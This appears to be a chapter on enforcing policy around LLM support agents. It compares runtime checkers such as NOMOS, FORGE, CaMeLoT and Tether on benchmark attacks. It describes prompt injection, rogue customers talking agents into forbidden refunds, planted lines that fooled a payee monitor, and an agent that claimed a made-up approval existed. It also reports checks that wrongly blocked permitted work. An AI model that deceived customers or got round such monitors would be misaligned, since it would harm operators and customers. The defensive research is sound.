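A support agent is in the same position as the compiler. The shop's agent serves every customer, so its database account can read every order. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the problem formally. Let **R** be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a resource *s* for a user and

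(user, *s*) ∉ **R**, but (agent, *s*) ∈ **R**.

Suppose an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent has access because it does administrative work. Checking the agent's permissions would allow the query, so the mediator has to check the employee's permissions instead.

Models don't reliably notice by themselves when a user requests someone else's data. *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At*, an article by the web agency Pixelworx, recounts a developer's test of three models in a small mock shop. The developer asked each agent to look up a stranger's order and to cancel it. Without an ownership check, the frontier model refused every cancellation but carried out every lookup, possibly because reading an order looks harmless. With the check, none of the three models leaked anything, and customers could still ask about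 their own orders. This is a second-hand account of one small test, so it is weak evidence of how often deployed agents leak data.

For lookups, a mediator can narrow the search instead of rejecting the call. In fissible's *verdict-storefront*, a demonstration from the same project, a customer, Alice, asks for an order that belongs to Bruno. The software takes Alice's identity from her session and searches only her orders, so the agent never receives Bruno's. In one recorded run, the model then wrongly described Alice's own order as Bruno's, but it disclosed nothing about Bruno.

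Hardy preferred a similar solution, which uses capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies a resource and carries permission to use it. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and no user could have given it one for a file they had no right to change. Tymshare first tried a simpler fix, a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

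### One refund request, step by step

Suppose a customer logs in and asks for a refund on order 4502, a £25 toaster. She writes that it arrived last week and stopped working yesterday. The shop has given its mediator this rule for `issue_refund`:

```
order = look up order_id in the shop's records

allow the refund only if
    the order exists
    order.account = session.account
    today - order.delivered <= 30 days
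    destination = order.payment_method
    0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded

otherwise reject and return the first condition that failed
```

The model accepts her claim and proposes a refund of £25 to the original card. The mediator holds the call and looks up order 4502. The order exists and belongs to the account in her session, but the shop's records show that it was delivered 41 days ago, so the third condition fails and the mediator rejects the call. If the customer offers a more convincing story, the model may propose the same refund again, but the mediator will still reject it because the rule uses only the delivery date in the shop's records.

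The other conditions stop other kinds of fraud. If she logged in as herself and gave a stranger's order number, the account would not match. If she had already received a refund, none of the amount paid would be left to refund. Two identical calls made at the same moment could still both pass if the mediator checked them before either refund appeared in the records. ScopeGate therefore requires a unique key for operations that must not run twice.

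In one airline task in τ²-bench, the customer tells this kind of lie to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents handled the task correctly in 16 out of 16 attempts with a check that read the booking records, and in at most one out of 16 without it. Reddy and colleagues note that a firmer prompt could not have helped, because the model already had the rule but was wrong about the facts.

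The check would also reject an honest customer if the courier had recorded the wrong delivery date, so the shop still needs an employee who can look into such cases.

### Writing the rules by hand

The most direct way to get rules is to have a programmer read the policy and write them. Reddy and colleagues wrote four rules for the airline tasks, which block ineligible cancellations, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to any record the agent has not yet read. With these rules, GPT-4o-mini's success rate over 250 attempts rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a repeat with three times as many attempts, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

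Blocking an agent's calls can make it more successful. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so a wrong cancellation ruins the task, but if a check blocks the call, the agent can still find the right action. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 came from tasks in which a check blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the others was small enough to be due to chance.

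The rules varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to see whether the block was justified. They included a fifth rule, on basic-economy tickets, in addition to the main four. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the success rate when they removed that rule and kept the other four.

| Rule | Calls rightly blocked | Calls wrongly blocked | Effect of removing the rule |
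|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read a record before changing it | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Basic-economy limits | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | +4 |
| Baggage allowance | 2 | 40 | +3 |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation rule with nearly all of the improvement. It is the only rule whose removal made the agent less successful, and it never blocked a correct call. But removing it lowered the agent's success by only 2 points, far less than the total gain of about 12, perhaps because other rules stopped some of the same calls. Its exact share of the gain is therefore uncertain. The baggage rule was harmful, since 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were correct.

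The rules also helped GPT-5.2, a stronger model. They blocked calls in 43 of its 250 attempts, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. The experiment was not repeated, and the 95% interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 points. Additional rules did not help in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforce much of the policy. Reddy and colleagues tested the rules on the same tasks they wrote them for, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

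### Compiling the rules from the policy

Writing rules by hand takes time, and somebody has to revise them whenever the policy changes. NOMOS automates most of the work in four passes:

1. PARSE splits the policy document into clauses.
2. EXTRACT asks a language model to turn each clause into candidate rules. The model must choose each condition from a fixed list, for which people have already written the code. It does this five times, and only rules that appear in a majority of the runs survive.
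3. RESOLVE compares each candidate with the definitions of the tools, using an ordinary program, and repairs or discards the defective ones.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the finished rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a log of every repair.

There are two types of rule. A forbidden rule blocks a call while some condition holds, such as an order that is no longer pending. A precondition blocks a call until some condition holds, such as the customer's confirmation. At run time, NOMOS takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent's claim that the customer has agreed has no effect.

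The third pass was essential because 29 of the 79 candidate rules in the airline policy and 7 of the 53 in the retail policy had a structural defect.

| Defect | Example | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Customers must authenticate before the agent does anything, including the lookup that authenticates them | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
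| The condition needs an argument that the tool lacks | A clause about travel insurance guards the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| Nothing can satisfy the condition | The airline agent must authenticate customers but has no tool for it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool | A condition on compensation also applies to new bookings | 11 | 2 |

The authentication rule would have made every retail conversation fail. RESOLVE repaired it by exempting the two lookup tools that identify a customer. To see how much such repairs matter, Yu and colleagues recompiled a fixed set of candidates with all of these checks turned off. Eight of the resulting 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A much larger model had the same problem, and one of its rules would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

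RESOLVE examines each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. It also cannot check whether a rule means the same as the policy clause it came from. For example, a telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay it. NOMOS turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time such a request makes sense. The rule was structurally sound, but Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

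After these repairs, NOMOS enforced ten airline rules and five retail rules. Yu and colleagues tested them with Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model, as the agent. They checked the calls that changed records against a separate set of hand-written rules. The share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks.

Part of this reduction depends on how one reads the policy. Both policies require the customer's confirmation before a change. If a single "yes" covers several changes the agent announced together, the shares were only 36.8% and 13.6% without NOMOS, and 2.6% and 5.3% with it. The airline agent also made far fewer changes under NOMOS, 116 compared with 353, but its success rate rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, although that difference could be chance. The retail agent made almost as many changes with NOMOS as without it,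 and its success rate hardly moved.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. One of these clauses restricts where a refund may go, so a shop that relied on the compiled rules would have had no protection against refunds to the wrong card and no warning that the rule was missing.

Yu and colleagues also compared NOMOS with a checker in the style of PolicyGuard, which uses a language model to read the whole conversation before each change. The two did not differ significantly in task success. The model-based checker made conversations 74% longer on average, while NOMOS made each decision in a few microseconds.

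### Rules over a history of events

Some policies depend on what happened earlier. For instance, the shop might allow a refund to a new gift card only if a supervisor has approved it, and the order's record may not contain the approval. FORGE handles these policies with an event graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an arrow leads from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When the agent proposes a call, FORGE can follow the arrows backwards and look for a result from the supervisor's approval tool. If a customer merely claims that a supervisor agreed, the graph records the claim as a message from the customer, so FORGE can distinguish it from an approval.

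FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. Before each action, FORGE collects facts about the action, the verified identity and the event graph, then works out everything that follows from these facts and the rules. The table explains each part of one rule that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for the airline tasks.

| Line of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Deny(a) :-` | Block *a* if all of the following lines are true |
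| `Actions(a),` | *a* is an action that the agent is about to take |
| `is_tool(a, "cancel_reservation"),` | The action is a call to the cancellation tool |
| `res_id = tool_arg(a, "reservation_id"),` | Take the reservation number from the call and name it `res_id` |
| `ReservationRetrieved(res_id),` | The agent has already looked up this reservation |
| `not CancellationAllowedFor(res_id).` | Nothing shows that the policy allows this cancellation |

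Further rules define `CancellationAllowedFor`, which is true for business-class tickets, flights the airline cancelled, bookings less than 24 hours old, and insured customers with a reason the insurance covers. Datalog treats anything it cannot derive as false, so if the facts establish none of these grounds, the last line is true and FORGE blocks the call.

If the agent has never looked up the reservation, the line about looking it up is false, and this rule doesn't block the cancellation. The airline policy therefore needs a separate requirement that the agent retrieve a reservation before cancelling it, and Palumbo and colleagues include one.

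Several rules may apply to the same call, and a single denial blocks it even if another rule allows it. If no rule denies or allows the call, FORGE follows the default the operator chose.

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in the airline and retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. With FORGE, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% in the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% in the retail tasks. Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2, which improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with FORGE than without it. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline runs, so even these models regularly proposed forbidden actions when serving mostly cooperative customers, who are an easier test than customers trying to defeat the policy.

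The event graph mattered more in a study of a medical research system in which several agents assess the side effects of drugs together. The system's policy requires an agent to get approval before it queries a database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With FORGE, they attempted 40 unapproved queries, received an error message with instructions for getting approval, and then obtained it. All 15 final answers were correct both with and without FORGE. Each approval covered only the agent session that had requested it, and a check on the single call could not have tested that condition.

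Palumbo and colleagues also use language models to translate written policies into Datalog. They check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the text, but neither check guarantees a faithful translation. FORGE's guarantee covers only the rules as written. It also holds only if every action passes through the monitor, but an agent's code can avoid FORGE by opening a network connection that the monitor does not intercept.

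The success rates for the three approaches can't be compared directly because each study used different models and settings. Task success is also an imperfect measure of compliance. In Yu and colleagues' retail tests without NOMOS, 52 of the 239 runs that the benchmark counted as successful contained a violation.

### Legitimate calls that a check refuses

Any rule can block something the policy allows, often because the rule differs slightly from the policy text. The airline policy states that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", but it lets these customers upgrade their cabin. NOMOS blocked every call to the tool that changes flights, including the upgrades. FORGE's rule for the same sentence applies only when the flights themselves change. The hand-written rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same mistake as NOMOS, so they could not detect it in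 their main comparison. They found it only after a separate model reviewed individual refusals.

The two systems also treat confirmation differently. In the airline tasks, FORGE accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, so a customer's agreement to a booking could also count for a later cancellation. NOMOS accepts each confirmation for only one attempt, which is safer but can frustrate honest customers. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking and the first call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, NOMOS required a new confirmation. Instead of asking for one, the agent told the customer it could not complete the booking and passed the case to a human. Missing confirmations accounted for 61% of NOMOS's 226 refusals in the airline tasks.

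In some jobs, a rule that stops attacks also blocks most honest tasks. Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, with a rule that the agent may contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user has named. In workplace chat tasks, this lowered the attack success rate from 70.5% to zero, but it also lowered the completion of honest tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because users often asked the agent to follow links or reply to people that it would find in messages. In banking tasks, where users usually name the person they want to pay or have paid them before, completion fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

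A correct refusal can still leave a customer without help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts because it never found a permitted alternative. Clear error messages may make this less common. FORGE shows the agent which rule it broke, and agents still completed 52 of the 68 airline runs in which it blocked something.

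A detailed message could also help an attacker, but the help is limited. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with GLM-5.2 as the attacker, giving it the reason for every refusal and letting it adapt its next attempt. ScopeGate still blocked all 29 unauthorised calls. For example, a customer who learns that the delivery date is too old still has no way to change it.

### When the check itself fails

A check is a program, so it can crash, for example when a record is missing or an argument has an unexpected form. The operator must decide in advance whether the mediator then lets the call through (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed).

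Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open. If one of their checks crashes, the software records the error and runs the tool, so a programming mistake does not block legitimate work. This is reasonable when the danger is a careless agent, but a rogue user can search for input that crashes the check and use it to get around the policy. ScopeGate fails closed and treats any error as a refusal, so one faulty rule can stop every refund until somebody repairs it.

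A check can also fail open without crashing. In NOMOS, when a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a forbidden rule lets it pass. Yu and colleagues found a serious case of this in AgentDojo. One of their forbidden rules was meant to block messages to unknown recipients by reading an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool in two of the test suites called it `recipients`, so the rule allowed every email. Similar mismatches in the workplace chat let 15 of 105 attacks succeed, and none succeeded after Yu and colleagues corrected the mismatches.

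The better choice depends on the tool and the purpose of the rule. For `issue_refund`, the shop should fail closed and pass the request to an employee, since a delay does less harm than a fraudulent payment. The ownership check on `find_order` should also fail closed, because the shop can't take back another customer's address after the agent discloses it. A rule that only prevents careless mistakes, such as a reminder to read a record before changing it, can safely fail open if other rules still protect the money and the data.

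## What a policy check cannot stop a user from doing

A mediator that blocks forbidden calls still leaves a persistent customer with several ways to get what the policy denies him. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested two published checkers against such customers by adding them to the agents in TACT-Bench, a retail test in which simulated customers try to talk an agent into forbidden actions. Tool-Guard, their version of ToolGuard, is an ordinary program with hand-written rules. It examines the arguments of a proposed call, the shop's database and the results of earlier lookups, but not the conversation. Policy-Guard, their version of PolicyGuard, uses a second language model, which reads the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for the tool before passing or blocking the call. Both check only calls that change something. When they block a call, they give the agent a reason and suggest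 a next step.

### What got past the two guards

Tool-Guard lowered the mean failure rate by 8.35 points (95% interval 0.8 to 18.1) and Policy-Guard by 9.41 points (95% interval 2.9 to 17.8). Both effects are uncertain. The table gives percentages, averaged or pooled over the six agents.

| | No guard | Tool-Guard | Policy-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ended in failure | 39.3 | 30.9 | 29.9 |
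| Forbidden or unauthorised action | 17.3 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
| Missed authorised outcome | 22.0 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Honest tasks completed | 92.7 | 95.6 | 85.9 |
| Honest conversations with a blocked call | – | 2.6 | 24.7 |
| Honest conversations in which a permitted call never got through | – | 0.0 | 8.1 |

In most of the remaining failures, the agent didn't achieve an outcome that was authorised. These failures hardly changed because a guard can block a tool call but can't make the agent propose one. Forbidden and unauthorised actions fell by about half with Tool-Guard and by more than 60% with Policy-Guard. About one attack in 12 still succeeded against Tool-Guard, and about one in 15 against Policy-Guard.

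The guards made less difference to agents that rarely proposed forbidden calls. Under attack, Tool-Guard blocked 25% of the record-changing calls from GPT-OSS-120B but only 5% of those from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's failure rate fell from 28.2% to 26.7%.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested Tool-Guard's rules on 23 forbidden calls outside any conversation, and the rules blocked 21. One of the two that passed sends a password-reset link to an email address already on the account. This is normally correct, but the customer has said she can no longer open that inbox, so the policy requires manual recovery. The other call refunds a purchase and lets the customer keep it. Its arguments match an approval in the database, so the violation is visible only in the conversation.

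Policy-Guard reads the conversation and can catch such calls, but it also blocks many honest customers. In one honest task, the shop had already approved a refund without a return. The agent found the approval, confirmed the details with the customer and proposed the refund. Policy-Guard blocked it three times because it found no separate proof that anyone had reviewed the claim, even though the approval was sufficient proof under the policy. The agent then passed the customer to a human. Tool-Guard never blocked a permitted call in the honest tasks. Agents completed more of these tasks with it than without it, probably because it caught some of their mistakes.

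Attacks that followed an honest task remained hard to stop. Hashemi Rad and colleagues tested both guards on a version of these attacks in which the customer gives curt commands. The failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 56.9% to 47.6% with Tool-Guard and 44.7% with Policy-Guard. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 51.3% to 47.2% with Tool-Guard and 46.1% with Policy-Guard. Part of Policy-Guard's improvement comes from the researchers' decision to exclude conversations that the agents handed to a human before the attack had begun. The two agents handed over 48 such conversations with Policy-Guard, compared with three when they had no guard.

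Checks reduced violations much more when the simulated customers were cooperative. In the airline tests of NOMOS, for example, the share of record-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. That figure counts calls rather than conversations, so it isn't directly comparable, but the customers also behave differently. With a cooperative customer, a violation is often the agent's own mistake, such as changing a booking before asking for confirmation. The check blocks the call, the agent asks, the customer agrees, and the change goes ahead. A rogue user would have confirmed straight away. Rogue users look for conditions they can meet just by saying something, or for ways to cause harm without a forbidden call.

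### Claims that no record can settle

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken. The shop's records show the price, the delivery date and the card she used, but not the kettle's condition on arrival. A check can confirm that she is within the 30-day limit, but it can't verify her claim or distinguish her from a customer who dropped the kettle and leaves that out.

A guard that reads the conversation helps only if the customer reveals the problem. The woman who could not access the inbox said so herself, which a careful liar would not have done. Refunds without a return were among the hardest scenarios in TACT-Bench. Without a guard, the six agents failed 83.3% of these attacks on average. That figure includes cases where an agent's only failure was not reaching the permitted outcome.

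The best remedy is to create a record the customer does not control. The shop could refund the kettle only after its warehouse has received and examined it, or send a technician to inspect a large item. TACT-Bench's retail policy does this for store credit. The agent may issue credit only if an approval process outside the chat has added an entry to the customer's account with a matching amount and email address, so a convincing story in the chat cannot satisfy the condition.

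The agent must not be able to write that record. Otherwise, a later check could accept an invented entry, such as the technician's finding in the sofa case, as evidence.

Better records close this gap when someone other than the customer can examine the evidence. Collecting that evidence also inconveniences honest customers, who have to send back a broken kettle and wait for their money, so a shop may prefer to accept some false claims on cheap items. If a customer reports that an item was missing from a parcel, there is nothing to send back. An employee can investigate the packing and delivery, but may end up with no better evidence than the agent had.

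### Rules that accept whatever the user names

Several defences against prompt injection, including ROPE and Google DeepMind's CaMeL, trust a value because the user supplied it. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan as a short program without reading any outside content, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text. Software then tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which describes an extension of CaMeL, reproduces a CaMeL banking rule that lets the agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. Otherwise, the call fails with the message "The password does not come from the user."

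This rule prevents a hostile email from choosing the password. CaMeLoT keeps CaMeL's assumption that the user's prompt is trustworthy, so the rule isn't meant to stop the user. If the shop paid refunds only to a card that the customer had named, a rogue user would satisfy the rule just by naming a card in his request.

A stronger rule compares the value with the operator's records. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested such a rule on recorded banking runs from AgentDojo. It flags a transfer if the payee has not appeared as a sender or recipient in account data that the agent retrieved earlier. With GPT-4o, it flagged 70.0% of successful attacks and 24.0% of honest runs. A rule that flagged any payment caught more of the attacks, 79.2%, but also flagged 44.0% of the honest runs.

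An attacker may be able to fake that history. In each flagged run, Kekatos and colleagues planted a line that looked like a directory entry and named the attacker's payee. The monitor then accepted the payee in 94% of the 403 flagged banking runs. A similar line worked in 99% of 203 flagged runs in which the agent sent email. The monitor accepted the line because of its format, so the attacker didn't have to persuade any model.

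They then changed the rule so that a payee counts as known only if it appears in the answer to a lookup the agent actually made. None of the planted lines worked against this version, and it flagged the same number of attacks and the same number of honest runs as before. The new rule would still fail against an attacker who controlled the tool that answers the lookup.

All of these were injection attacks on honest users, but a rogue user can also change the genuine records. If the shop pays refunds to any card on the account, the user can add a new card and request a refund to it five minutes later. The agent then looks up the account and correctly finds that the card is listed. Kekatos and colleagues propose trusting only entries older than the current session, but the benchmark records lacked the data to test this. The shop can do better by refunding only the card that paid for the order,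 because the customer can't later change which card that was.

A better rule is therefore enough when a recorded fact determines where the money may go. Banks often have no such fact, because customers must be able to pay new people. For those payments, the bank has to rely on the customer's instruction or have someone else review the payment.

### Confirmation from the wrong person

Many policies require the agent to describe a change and get the customer's agreement before making it, and both NOMOS and FORGE can enforce this rule. This rule protects customers from the agent's mistakes and from instructions planted by strangers, but a rogue user will simply confirm a refund he isn't entitled to. In the sofa case, the message that led to the forbidden replacement began with "Yes, please proceed".

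Some simulated customers in TACT-Bench claim to authorise the exception themselves. One told Claude Opus 4.8 that she was verbally approving her own store credit and asked it to note this. The model replied that a verbal authorisation did not meet the requirement. A program can distinguish such a claim from a valid approval only if its rule specifies whose approval counts.

Existing collections of agent runs are not much help in testing this. Kekatos and colleagues searched three of them for cases where the user gave permission before a risky action. They found none in AgentDojo, where the user speaks only once. In STAC, a collection of 483 attacks assembled from individually harmless calls, 0.6% of the runs had permission before the harmful step. In τ-bench, 52.5% of 1,980 conversations had permission before the risky action. They conclude that conversations like those in τ-bench would allow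 proper tests of approval rules. That is true for attacks on honest users, but all of these approvals came from the customer, so a rogue user could satisfy the same rule with one word.

Against a rogue user, approval has to come from someone with authority over the money, through a channel that the customer cannot write to. CaMeLoT has a rule of this kind for an agent that assists a company's security team. The agent can disconnect a computer from the network, but its plan must first include a request for approval from the incident-response staff. For this one action, the rule is:

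**AG**(call_isolate_host ⇒ request_ir_approval_called)

**AG** means "at every point on every possible path through the plan", and the arrow means "only if". As written, the rule requires the agent to have asked for approval, but does not require that anyone granted it. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs, when nobody has answered yet, so a separate check at run time has to confirm the approval. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that an approval should name the exact payee and amount. A supervisor's approval of a £20 refund could then not be used for a £200 refund.

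Having a person decide closes this gap only if that person has better evidence than the agent. A supervisor who reads only the agent's summary gets the customer's story secondhand. The two-version emails described earlier could mislead the supervisor too. Supervisors' time is also expensive, so a shop will probably ask them to approve only refunds above a certain amount.

### Permitted calls in a forbidden sequence

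Suppose the shop requires a supervisor's approval for any refund above £50. A customer asks for £40 back for a toaster, then £40 for a lamp and £40 for a fan. Each call is below the limit, so he receives £120 without a supervisor seeing the requests. The shop wanted to limit the total refunded without approval, but its rule limits only the size of each refund.

The shop can fix this by adding up earlier refunds:

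```
recent = total refunded to session.account in the last 30 days

if recent + amount > 50
    require a supervisor's approval for this refund
```

The first refund still goes through. The second would bring the total to £80, so the mediator holds it until a supervisor approves. The mediator should take the total from the shop's records rather than the conversation, because otherwise the customer could start a new chat for each item.

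Kekatos and colleagues divide policies into four classes by the information a monitor needs. The shop examples in this table illustrate their classes.

| Class | What the decision depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | The proposed call alone | No single refund above £50 without approval |
| Relational history-dependent | Data from earlier events | Refund only to the card that an earlier lookup returned for this order |
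| Metric history-dependent | Earlier events and when they happened | No third refund within six hours without approval |
| Content-semantic | The meaning of free text | No refund if the customer describes accidental damage |

They write the history-dependent policies in metric first-order temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. One of their general rules is:

□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ◆ approved(*a*))

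The square means "always", ∀*a* means "for every *a*", and the diamond means "at some earlier time". Under this rule, the agent may delete or cancel something only if there was an earlier approval for it. Rules in this language can also set time limits, such as requiring consent within the last 24 hours. A program called MonPoly reads the list of events and reports every violation, so developers do not have to write new history-tracking code for each policy.

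Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules of this kind to recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC, but also 29.3% of the honest AgentDojo runs. We can learn little from these results about the value of history, because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals. The approval condition was therefore never met, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of honest runs, which would make them useless for blocking calls.

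None of the three attack collections the researchers examined records when events happened, so they wrote their own logs to test time limits. In one test, MonPoly flagged the third action on a device within six hours but allowed it when the actions were more spread out. The shop could limit refunds in the same way. The test shows that the language can express such a rule, but not how well the rule would work against real customers, who could wait until the six hours had passed.

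CaMeLoT checks the order of steps before the agent calls any tool. It converts the agent's plan into a finite-state machine, a map of the paths the plan could take. A program called a model checker then tests every path against the rules. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the language model, which rewrites the plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for the security team's agent, such as confirming which computer is affected before disconnecting it, and one unsafe plan that broke each rule. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL that only tracked where values came from rejected one. The researchers deliberately chose rules that are hard to express in CaMeL, so this comparison doesn't show that CaMeL is generally weak.

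In a second test, a model wrote the plans from users' requests. One user reported a colleague's suspicion about a computer and asked the agent to skip the approval because time was short. CaMeLoT assumes that users are trustworthy, but a rogue user might make a similar request. CaMeLoT rejected the unsafe plan in all four cases.

CaMeLoT would not catch the three £40 refunds. It does not model values, so it cannot add up the amounts, and it does not track how many times a loop runs. The customer also makes his requests one at a time, so the agent might write a separate plan for each one, and each plan would contain one permitted refund.

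Other monitors track what has happened to the data. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that run commands on a computer, and its threat model includes a malicious user. Tether first runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests. It works out what the command read, wrote and tried to send, and checks these actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

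Each file has a label, such as Public or Sensitive, which Tether updates after each permitted action. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, which the policy allows. If the agent then copies a sensitive inventory into the report, Tether changes the report's label to Sensitive and blocks the same upload command when the agent repeats it. The label would also follow the inventory through any number of intermediate copies, so the policy needs only one rule about uploads.

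Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and raised false alarms in 4.7% of 1,590 honest runs. Auto Mode, a language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code, caught 91.6% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 9.7% of the honest runs. When the researchers gave Auto Mode their policy, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, but it caught only 89.2% of the attacks.

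Tether's perfect score applies only to runs whose actions it could trace and interpret, which excluded background processes and databases. The researchers had also refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it might perform worse on new tasks. In a separate test, an attacking agent could adapt to Tether's decisions. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the developers fixed the gaps it found, but this test had only ten tasks.

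A support agent could use similar labels for facts that should restrict later actions. For example, the banking caller admitted to holding another firm's payroll. If his account had then carried a label for disputed money, a simple rule could have blocked his later transfer. But a program cannot easily recognise such an admission in free text, so a language model or an employee would have to add the label.

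Better rules can stop these sequences, but only if the operator has anticipated them. The operator also has to know which actions belong to the same person. A customer with three accounts could get three refund allowances, unless the shop also added up refunds by payment card or delivery address.

### Harm in the agent's reply

A mediator that checks only tool calls does not check the agent's replies to the customer. Suppose the shop allows a gift recipient to ask about delivery. `find_order` returns the delivery date, but also the buyer's name, home address and payment details. The mediator permits the lookup because the agent needs the date. If the recipient then asks where the buyer lives, the agent could disclose the address in its reply without making another tool call.

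In one family of attacks in TACT-Bench, a user tries to obtain records of another person's pharmacy purchases. Without a guard, the six agents failed 56.3% of these attacks on average. Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard don't check calls that only read data, so neither would stop an agent from looking up a record and repeating it to the wrong person.

Rules about the order of tool calls do not help much here either. Kekatos and colleagues applied their five general rules to R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe records involved privacy leaks, false information or dangerous advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of calls.

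The most reliable way to prevent disclosure is to keep the data away from the model. The shop could write a separate lookup for gifts that returns only the item and its delivery date. If the agent has to verify a customer's postcode, a tool could compare the postcode the customer gives with the one on record, return only "match" or "no match", and limit the number of attempts. Sistla and colleagues apply the same principle in their test policy, which prevents the agent from reading any file labelled Secret. They proved that secret data never enters the agent's context under this policy if Tether correctly detects what each command reads.

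This works for data the agent does not need, but some replies are harmful without disclosing a record. The agent might promise a refund the policy does not allow, or tell the customer that a made-up approval exists, as it did in the store-credit case. A second model could read each reply before the customer sees it, but it could make the same kinds of mistakes as Policy-Guard. An employee could review replies about large sums or legal commitments. For ordinary conversations, no known check reliably catches every false or harmful statement without also blocking useful ones.

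Even a correct reply can help an attacker. Hashemi Rad and colleagues point out that in the sofa case, the agent told the customer what to pretend when it explained the procedure. Honest customers need the same explanation, so hiding the procedure would be a poor solution. The shop should have the mediator check for the technician's report before allowing the replacement.

### Permitted actions with a forbidden purpose

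Suppose a man buys a £100 gift card from the shop with money from a fraud. He then asks the agent to move the balance to a new digital card and send it to an accomplice. If the policy lets customers send gift cards to friends, the tool call meets every condition, because the account and the card are his and the amount is correct. An honest customer's request to send a birthday present would produce the same call, so no rule about the call's arguments can block one without blocking the other.

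This is the same problem as the money-mule cases in Pai and Xian's banking test, most of which the agents missed. Sistla and colleagues give an example from outside customer service, in which a coding agent puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit. They argue that no formal monitor can prevent such attacks without blocking useful work. They estimate that 28.2% of runs in one of their benchmarks and 22.1% in the other require someone or something to judge the content. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of those outside Tether's main test.

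They suggest that a language model could classify the content and pass the result to the formal monitor. The monitor would then apply the policy consistently, but any guarantee would depend on the classifier being right. A rogue user can also choose what the classifier reads. The man with the gift card has no reason to mention the fraud, and if he says the card is a birthday present, the classifier may have no evidence of fraud.

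Human reviewers can ask for documents, compare several accounts or delay a payment while they investigate. But attacks are rare, so most of the customers they investigate will be honest. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and a monitor catches every attack but raises false alarms in 4.7% of honest conversations, the rate measured for Tether. Reviewers would see about 47 honest customers for every attacker. They would need time to examine each case properly and could still approve a well-prepared fraud.

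No known rule, record or review closes this gap completely, but the shop can limit its losses without knowing the customer's purpose. It could cap the value of gift cards that one account can send in a month, and hold large transfers for a day so it can cancel them if the bank reports a stolen card. Honest customers would face the same limits, so the shop must decide how much to inconvenience them to reduce the fraud it cannot recognise.

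## How a tool quietly collects and sends out data

Spending caps and delays limit what a dishonest customer can take, but they don't stop a dishonest tool from copying data during calls that the policy allows. The shop has to give its `send_email` package each customer's address and the text of each message, and the agent can't see what the package does with them.

### What the agent hands over

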